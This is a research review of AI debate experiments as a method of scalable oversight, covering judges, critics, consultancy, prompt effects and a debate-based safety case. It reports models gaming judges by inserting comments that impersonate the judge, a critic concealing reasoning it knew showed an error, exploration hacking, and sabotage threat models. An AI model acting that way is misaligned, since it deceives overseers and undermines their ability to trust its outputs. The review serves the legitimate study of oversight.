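The evidence for the first condition is good. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge working alone. The gpt-oss critic made more mistakes than its judge, so following it could only have done harm. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a stronger one also reduced debate's advantage, as this explanation predicts.

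All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose debates didn't help the judge. Researchers often cite this advantage as a reason to use models as critics, but it isn't enough to make their debates helpful.

The evidence about checking is weaker. No person verified the reviewer's labels, and the reviewer belongs to the same model family as one of the judges it rated at 100%. The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss on those grounds. But both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Pairing a good critic with a judge who merely repeats it would settle the question, but none of the five pairings did this.

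### What happened in three debates

The paper illustrates its explanation with three debates and also prints their full transcripts, which don't entirely match the summaries.

One debate concerns a program that builds an n-node tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program only rejects totals below n. According to the summary, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge checked this and found a failing case. But in the transcript, the critic's speech says that the program works. In its reasoning before the speech, the critic works out the correct minimum and notes that the program would wrongly accept a total of 2 for a two-node tree, but then recalls an instruction to always present its position as correct.

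The judge tested a three-node tree with a total of 3, found that the program produced a tree with a total of 5, and ruled against both debaters. The critic's reasoning appears in the transcript as part of its speech, and the proposer's next speech mentions the two-node case, so the judge may also have seen that reasoning. If so, the judge was helped by an admission that the critic had tried to hide.

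In the logic example, the critic again agreed with a wrong solution. It noticed that the proposer's grid contained the input pattern twice but decided this wasn't an error. The judge checked the same point, found that the pattern appeared only once in each of the puzzle's examples, and rejected the grid. The judge did some checking in both cases, but in neither did the critic persuade it to reject a wrong solution.

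The third debate is meant to show gpt-oss-20B ignoring a valid objection, but the critic didn't raise one. The critic says that the program fails when the input is 0, and the summary repeats this, but the program in the transcript has a line that handles 0 correctly. The critic was attacking a simpler program that the proposer hadn't written, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The judge still approved a faulty program, because it took some of its "expected" answers from the proposer's own formula instead of checking them properly.

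These discrepancies don't affect the scores in the tables, but they make the three stories unreliable, so the best evidence for the explanation is statistical.

On code, critics also objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of debates, usually after tracing the program incorrectly. In one example, the critic left out a line that reduces a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. On the logic puzzles, critics raised false objections in less than 2% of debates, perhaps because a false rule is easy to test against the examples.

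### Rebuttals

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the three pairings where debate helped. The judge gave the same verdict with and without those speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. With the smallest Qwen judge, the extra speeches switched 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but the error rate barely changed. Leaving them out also cut the cost per problem, from about six cents to two for the larger Qwen pairing.

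Rebuttals had little to add in this design because the critic's opening already contained its reasoning, neither side could change its position, and the two often agreed. A rebuttal did help the weakened judge in Google DeepMind's study of debate training, where the critic had learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, and they say that later speeches might still be useful in training.

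### The June rewrite

In the first version of the accompanying post, Elasky and colleagues described debate as a way to reduce a large judgment to a small claim that the judge can verify. In June 2026, they rewrote the post and added three pairings on competition mathematics. They now say that debate helps once the judge is above a "capabilities threshold", which varies by subject. They count five of eight pairings as successes, including gpt-oss on mathematics, although debate had not helped gpt-oss on code.

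The mathematics results look weaker beside a judge who sees only the answer.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In all three pairings, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse after hearing the consultant than after reading the answer alone. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes largely from avoiding that drop. The post counts gpt-oss as a success, but its judge did just as well with no speeches as with debate. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the answer alone, by about five points. As with the change of prompt, how much debate seems to help depends on what it is compared with.

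Mathematics is also an awkward addition because the May version argued against using it. In pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. A critic could then correctly attack the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer. The rewrite says the researchers improved the answer labels for one of the three problem sets, but better labels don't fix the flawed reasoning.

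A capability threshold doesn't explain the code results very well either. With the original prompts, gpt-oss-20B was the most accurate of the three code judges when it saw only the answer, yet debate didn't help it. The rewrite's other explanation, that this judge's critic was no better than the judge itself, is simpler.

The May version says that successful judges check the critic's claims. The biggest change in the rewrite is its claim that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself. The evidence is the judge's recall (the share of cases the judge identified correctly) when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

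| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The drop is largest for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that had supposedly checked its work in 98% of its correct verdicts on code. Perhaps it does trace the code but finds what the critic led it to expect. The problems the critic got wrong were probably also harder, so some of the drop would occur even with an independent judge. Showing the judge the same problem twice, once with a critic that agrees and once with one that disagrees, would separate the two effects.

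If the judge mostly copies the critic, its labels are only as trustworthy as the critic. The experiment would then be encouraging for using a strong model to grade another strong model's work, but less encouraging for supervision by a weaker judge.

### Objections from readers

A commenter whom the researchers address as Julian, apparently Julian Michael of the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 might favor debate automatically. The metric rewards judges who use both labels, and a consultant makes a judge approve more often. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40, even though neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

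Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who approved solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in approval rates accounts for about one of the 14 points.

They also reported debate's lead using two other measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions the judge approves and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so random guessing scores 50% no matter how often the judge approves.

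| Debaters and task | Lead in accuracy | Lead in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 7.6 points | 14.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 10.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, logic | 10.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, mathematics | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, mathematics | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |

All ten leads are statistically significant, which answers the objection, but the gains are smaller in plain accuracy, the measure most other debate studies use. These figures compare debate only with consultancy, so they don't address the lack of a gain over the answer-only judge for gpt-oss on mathematics.

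The same commenter said that a critic who is allowed to agree is "just" a "scaffolded grader", and that research on oversight needs to test debaters who are really opposed. The researchers accepted that their debates are not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they plan to train models in both kinds of debate. Because no debater had to defend an answer it believed to be wrong, the results don't show whether the judge finds the correct answer when a capable debater lies.

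Another reader pointed out that the debaters and judge always came from the same family of models. A judge might understand a related critic better, but might also share its blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots more likely and promised to test judges from other families. They also haven't tested tasks such as research proposals, where no program can grade the answer and an experimenter would have trouble telling whether the critic was better than the judge.

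## Judges with prior beliefs: people and weaker models, 2025 and 2026

Most debate experiments use a separate naive judge to estimate what the judge would have answered without the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, instead records every judge's answer before and after the debate. Comparing the two answers shows how many judges corrected a mistake and how many gave up a right answer.

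### Ten discoveries

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Judges first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and roughly half got it right. Judges then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research but decided such flights weren't viable.

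Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debates used no hidden text or quote checker. The prompt forbade the debaters to concede and made each argue from the general belief that matched its statement, even against its own knowledge. The debater with the false statement therefore had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent described Concorde. This rule kept the debaters in disagreement, but it also made the debater with the false statement defend a claim less plausible than the one the judge had to assess.

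No outside expert checked the statements, and some pairs are questionable. For example, the "false" statement about the 1970s is fairly close to the truth, because Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971.

### What people did after a debate

The five human experiments involved 507 people, 493 of whom appear in the results. In two of them, people discussed the debate in a group after giving their own second answer. The table shows accuracy before any discussion.

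| Experiment | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

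The paper's main result is the first row, a gain of 16 points (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But this group started well below chance, and more than half of its gain only brought it up to 50%. Its final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. The next two groups did the same task up to that point, so it makes sense to combine all three. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, with 58 correcting a mistake and 25 abandoning a right answer. This gain of about ten points is smaller but rests on much more evidence.

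The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The combined debate groups gained 10.2 points and the consultancy group lost 2.5, but with only 80 consultancies, the margin of error on that 12.7-point difference is about 15 points. Consultancy raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. In the first debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

In that group, people with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy after the debate, and people with the wrong one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still less than half. Debate seems to have helped both, although neither change is statistically significant by itself.

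The researchers also grouped judges of the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.586, this is 62.8%, so the improvement is about what averaging of errors alone would produce. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

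### The instructions for model judges

Models already know most of these facts, so few of them start with the wrong belief. The researchers therefore assigned each model judge a belief with a system prompt they call GPB, for "general prior belief". The prompt tells the judge that it has a particular belief about the topic and instructs it to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and not to refuse to answer. Half of the judges get the true belief and half the false one.

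Under the prompt for the final verdict, the judge must also take its earlier belief into account and ignore its general knowledge, but it may change its mind if the debate gives it strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a judge may find these instructions contradictory. A judge that keeps a false belief may be unpersuaded or may just be staying in character.

The table shows accuracy before and after debate for single judges, with and without an assigned belief.

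| Judge | No assigned belief | Right belief assigned | Wrong belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
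| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

When the model judges had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Six of the eight models finished with higher accuracy than the combined human groups, Qwen matched the human groups, and Gemma did worse. The paper's title could therefore mislead readers into thinking that people are the better judges. The large models had little room to improve. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would also explain why their model judges gained less than those in the hidden-passage study by Khan and colleagues.

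The system prompt had a much larger effect than the debate did. Before reading the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when the prompt gave it the true belief and 13% of the time when the prompt gave it the false one.

The three small models also strongly favored whichever argument came first. Llama, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Much of the small models' decline after debate is therefore due to position bias and is weak evidence of how well they weigh arguments.

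The researchers tried two other ways of giving these small models a belief. One added a demographic profile to the prompt. The other, "persona capping", changed the model's internal activations. They recorded the activations while the model played characters such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, and compared them with its usual activations to find a direction associated with each character. They then kept the activations from falling below a threshold in that direction. With capping alone, the models' first answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt and 79% for all three methods together. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the small models under any of these methods.

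### How opposite shifts cancel

With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved judges toward their initial beliefs. This helped judges who started out correct and hurt those who started out wrong, and the average over both groups hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%.

An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose 100 judges have the right belief and 100 the wrong one.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
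|---|---|---|
| Right belief | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Wrong belief | 15 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| All | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |

The average suggests that the debates did nothing, although they made one group better and the other worse. In general, if s is the share of judges with the right belief,

overall change = s × (change with the right belief) + (1 − s) × (change with the wrong belief)

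If 80% of the judges had the right belief, the same debates would raise accuracy by 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points, and if only 20% did, accuracy would fall by 3.6 points. So the average change in accuracy depends partly on which judges the experimenter chose.

For Claude, the two shifts in the basic experiment are small enough to be chance. They were larger when the researchers asked about a related subtopic after the debate, at +7.6 and −9.1 points, and the same pattern appeared in all seven experiments with panels of judges. The pattern was clearer for GPT-5.2, whose judges gained 13.1 points with the right belief and lost 11.1 with the wrong one, while the average rose by one point. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief.

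Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy as a judge fell from 92% to 75% when its initial belief was right, and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was wrong. A lone consultant argues against the judge's belief half the time, and Claude often switched to the consultant's answer.

It is hard to say how much of the shift after debate came from the arguments, because the prompts also differed. Only the final prompt tells the judge to use its belief and ignore what it knows. A judge with a false belief might have first answered a few questions correctly from its own knowledge, then got them wrong after the debate just by following that instruction. Giving judges the final prompt without a debate would test this. The wording may have affected the baseline and the debate differently, as with the judge on code problems whose prompt Elasky and colleagues simplified.

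### Judges chosen for their views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited human judges based on their existing beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, of whom 68 remained after further checks. Half of these had mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

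The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The debaters could cite web sources, and the researchers included misinformation so that the wrong side also had something to cite.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
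|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven points. The abstract says that it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for skeptics, but these figures are debate's lead over consultancy after the session. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse.

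The breakdown by the consultant's position explains why. When judges were right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges abandoned the right answer 60% of the time and skeptics 39%. Across all consultancies, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 78% of the time and skeptics 67%. Skeptics may just be harder to persuade, which is useful when the consultant is wrong half the time. However, Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the advantage of debate (p = 0.13).

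The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy. Believing that vaccines are safe doesn't help a person judge whether talking can leave droplets in the air for eight minutes. In the October 2026 experiment, by contrast, judges in the first debate group started at 62% accuracy if they held the right general belief and 20% if they held the wrong one. The COVID-19 study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can correct a false belief, even though its judges had stronger views.

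The order of the experiments may also have favored debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practiced. Accuracy before the sessions was similar in both experiments, which suggests the debate judges didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at questioning an AI.

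### Model judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues then built model judges to resemble the people in their study by giving GPT-4o personas. Each persona listed one participant's age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and other details, along with their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In the "private" version, only the judge saw the persona. In the "public" version, the debaters saw it too and were told to keep it in mind and "use it to your advantage". All debaters were also told that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

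| Judge of debates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o, private persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o, public persona | 78.5% |

Every kind of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The gap was largest for Qwen, at 19 points. Telling the debaters about the judge made almost no difference, perhaps because both sides received the same profile and could tailor their arguments equally well.

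Extra rules about evidence in the persona prompt may explain most of the eight-point gain that Rahman and colleagues attribute to human-like personas. They conclude that such personas make models better judges, which would be odd, since half the personas came with false beliefs about the subject. Under the extra rules, evidence counts as verified only if it comes with a source address, and the judge must challenge claims without a proper citation and notice repetition. The prompt without a persona has only a general question about how well the debaters support their claims. The rules could plausibly matter, because a stricter instruction of this kind changed how a judge used evidence in the 2024 quotation tests. A better control would have used the same evidence rules without a persona.

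Giving GPT-4o a persona also did not make its verdicts on debates more like those of the person it imitated. The model agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one, so these personas are not a good substitute for human judges of debates. In consultancy, agreement rose from 52.2% without a persona to 64.7% with one.

### Opinions formed during the debate

A judge who starts without an opinion can form one from the first speech. In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so they compared people who had read different versions.

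People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the 8.6-point shift in verdicts from rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a bias, but it may not be due to speaking order. There were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each one, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the first two may have been easier. Swapping the speakers within each story would have avoided this problem.

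People who notice the manipulation may be less likely to be swayed by it. The 88 people who correctly said which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### Answering from knowledge, or trusting the model

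A person can also start with an opinion about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this could explain part of an influential 2022 result. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions with a chatbot's help, and the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

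Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepting the model's answer. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story and little knowledge to draw on, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

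The strategy can beat both partners without anyone checking the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model is right with probability m whether or not the person knows. Then

accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k) × m

If the person knows the answer to 40% of the questions (k) and the model is right 65% of the time (m), the pair scores 79%. On a four-option test, the model alone would score 65%, and the person alone would score 55% by guessing on the questions they don't know. But on questions too hard for the person, k is zero and the pair is only as reliable as the model.

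The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even when people question the model carefully. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy likely contributed to the result.

Their own experiments gave people questions that were mostly too hard for them to answer from what they already knew. In the first experiment, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people using it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which was no better than the model alone.

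In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4 scored 75%. After the research, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

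Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with open consultancy and with simple deference, the score a person would get by always accepting the model's answer. A stricter baseline for a debate study would combine deference with the judge's own knowledge, and would require no extra debates. The experimenter would record the judge's answer and confidence before the debate, and ask the debater model which answer it would choose if free to pick. The baseline answer would be the judge's when the judge's confidence is above a threshold fixed in advance, and the model's otherwise. If judges score no higher after the debate than this baseline, the debate has not improved on judges answering what they already know and trusting the model for the rest.

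The October 2026 study collected the judges' half of this baseline but doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers consider a weaker model, chose it 93% of the time without a debate. The human judges would therefore probably have scored far above the 58.6% they reached after Opus's debates if they had accepted its own answers instead. Deferring fails when the model answers dishonestly or lacks the facts, so the experimenter should also score judges separately on the questions the model answers incorrectly. On those questions, deferring always gives the wrong answer, so a judge who does better after the debate than before it must have learned from the arguments or guessed luckily.

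## From judge accuracy to claims about oversight

As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct answer in 76% of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran. That result supports the claim that debate would help people supervise stronger AI only if three conditions hold. The judge's accuracy has to come from more than the wording of a prompt and a lucky choice of questions. Experimenters have to be able to set up a debate just as well when they don't know the answers. And the judge has to stay accurate when the debaters have been trained, not just prompted, to win.

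### Wording and chance

Studies of model judges outside debate show that a prompt can change a judge's behavior while barely changing its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, using a minimal prompt, a longer one with examples or a very detailed one. The judges could see the reference answers and averaged 96.5% accuracy. Switching prompts changed accuracy by an average of 0.4 points but changed leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that were wrong answers marked correct, by 18.1 points. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one.

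Those percentages are based on few verdicts. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. At the two leniency rates, about 17 or 11 of the 21 would be wrong answers it approved. The judges may also look more accurate than they were, because for 553 of the answers the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth. Still, wrong approvals do the most harm in training, and an accuracy figure doesn't separate them from wrong rejections. Similarly, in assigned consultancy, a prompt that makes the judge trust every adviser less may lead the judge to reject as many extra right answers as wrong ones, which leaves accuracy the same.

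The effect of a prompt also depends on which model is judging. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judges using nine prompting strategies in 27 languages. The strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, the judge model 8.7%, and the combination of judge and strategy a further 5.6%. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so these results reflect the judges' generosity more than their accuracy. But the simpler prompt for judging code also affected accuracy differently across judges, improving it for one and reducing it for another.

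Many prompt effects in debate experiments are only a few points, and chance can easily produce differences that small. The table uses Miller's formula to calculate the standard error for a judge with 75% accuracy. The sample sizes come from three tests by Khan and colleagues: the final human trial, the test of quotation tags, and the comparison of stronger and weaker debaters.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin for a difference between two independent runs |
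|---|---|---|
| 47 | 6.3 points | 17.5 points |
| 150 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |

These figures assume one verdict per question. The human trial had several verdicts per question, which removes some of the noise but doesn't make up for having only 47 questions. If each prompt has its own set of questions, an experimenter needs about 1,600 questions per prompt for a three-point difference to be statistically significant.

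Testing both prompts on the same debates helps a lot, because only the verdicts that change matter. A three-point gain on 400 questions is a net gain of 12 correct verdicts. If the new prompt corrects 16 verdicts and makes 4 correct ones wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01). If it corrects 46 and makes 34 wrong, the net gain is the same, but p is about 0.2.

### Verdicts a program cannot read

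Some apparent effects come from the software. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of models judge the same answers and then argue about their verdicts for up to three rounds. When they paired Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But when the program couldn't read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The program didn't save the raw responses or count these failures.

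An invented example shows how this could produce a gain. Suppose the program can't read 40% of first-round verdicts, answer A is correct half the time, and readable verdicts are right 80% of the time. First-round accuracy is then

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

If every verdict in the last round is readable, accuracy rises to 80% even if no model has changed its answer. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, so they don't attribute the gain to the discussion.

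Unreadable output can look like perfect performance. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) scored a model's probabilities with the Brier score, where zero is perfect. Some debates scored zero because the model hadn't given a valid probability.

### Tuning with and without the answers

An experimenter who knows the answers can keep changing the prompts until the judge scores well. Nobody can do this when the answers are unknown, so a tuned debate may do better in an experiment than in use. Part of the improvement may also be luck. If an experimenter tests ten equally good prompts, each on its own 150 questions, the best score will be about five points too high on average. Testing the winning prompt on new questions corrects for this, but the experimenter still needed an answer key to find that prompt.

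Khan and colleagues answered this objection well when they chose debater prompts by win rate, which requires no answer key and doesn't reward concessions. Experimenters can also check some of a judge's habits without a key. They can swap the order of the answers and count how many verdicts change, or remove the "verified" marks from one side's quotes and see whether the judge trusts that side less. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues compared, those whose verdicts depended less on order were more accurate (r = −0.957), though the comparison used only one dataset.

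Tuning for persuasion is also a problem because a persuasive answer may not be true. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct, so training a model against such verdicts fails. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained on math problems easily got judges with no special training to accept ordinary wrong solutions. In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, the model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

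Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for pointing out errors, and in the DeepMind study it largely did. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results, not to train the debaters. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when they trained directly on the correct answers. The gain at the peak was small, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The study is good evidence that tuning for persuasion can work without correct answers to train on if there is an opponent, although it covers only one kind of task.

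### Prompts that training overrides

The DeepMind study also raises a difficulty for research on debater prompts, because training can override the prompt. The researchers told the critic either to confirm correct solutions and object only to significant flaws, or to make the strongest case against the solution. Since the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, both versions ended up equally adversarial and prone to nitpicking. In another run, the researchers prompted the model writing the solutions to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore the instruction during training, and its accuracy peaked about as high as with the normal prompt.

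The wording of a debater's prompt may therefore matter much less after training than it does in an evaluation. Rules backed by a penalty, such as the critic's word limit, seem to stay effective longer. The judge's prompt may also keep its influence, at least if developers leave the judge untrained, as the DeepMind researchers did.

Sudhir and colleagues point out a related limitation of their own benchmark and earlier debate experiments. All of them rely on models arguing for false answers when told to, on the assumption that a misaligned model would behave in a reasonably similar way.

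### What a safety case needs from debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Such a document, called a safety case, lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

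1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers no more than a small share of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps this error rate from rising too far.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The error rate in these claims about oversight is the trained agent's, which can't be inferred directly from the judge's accuracy. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out over training. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to cause them.

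If a hypothetical judge gets 24% of debates wrong at random, an honest debater still wins 76% of the time and training favors honesty. A second hypothetical judge gets only 5% wrong, but it always sides with a speech that ends in a fake verdict. Few prompted debaters would try this, but a trained one could learn to do it every time. The NYU group's untrained judge had a milder form of this weakness.

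A safety case therefore needs a limit on the judge's systematic error, and evaluations with prompted debaters can help measure that error. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in which researchers could compare verdicts with known answers in mathematics, and at least look for known biases in other fields. They acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over, that judges may have biases nobody has thought of, and that it is unclear how much error would be acceptable. The judge in their sketch is a model imitating people, so developers would also have to test how well it imitates them.

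Adding more judges would help only if they made different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Voudouris and colleagues suggesting that diverse juries could protect against systematic errors. But when Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same Qwen3 model, the correlation between the votes' errors was at least 0.94. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

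Prompted evaluations can't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Developers would also need evidence that the models aren't exploration hacking, which means avoiding successful strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that models won't do this. Google DeepMind made a more modest check by matching debaters from slightly different stages of training against each other. Neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run. This suggests learning had leveled off, but there could still be a better strategy that neither side had tried.

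The sketch also depends on a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments don't help a debater win. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Guan and Hou tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to do this on QuALITY, but the models hardly learned. The estimates were right only about 60% of the time, even though the model making them had the passage. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method, not to the size of the models. But the models were small, the debates were shallow, and some runs had little more than a hundred training steps, so model size and limited computing power seem at least as likely to be the cause.

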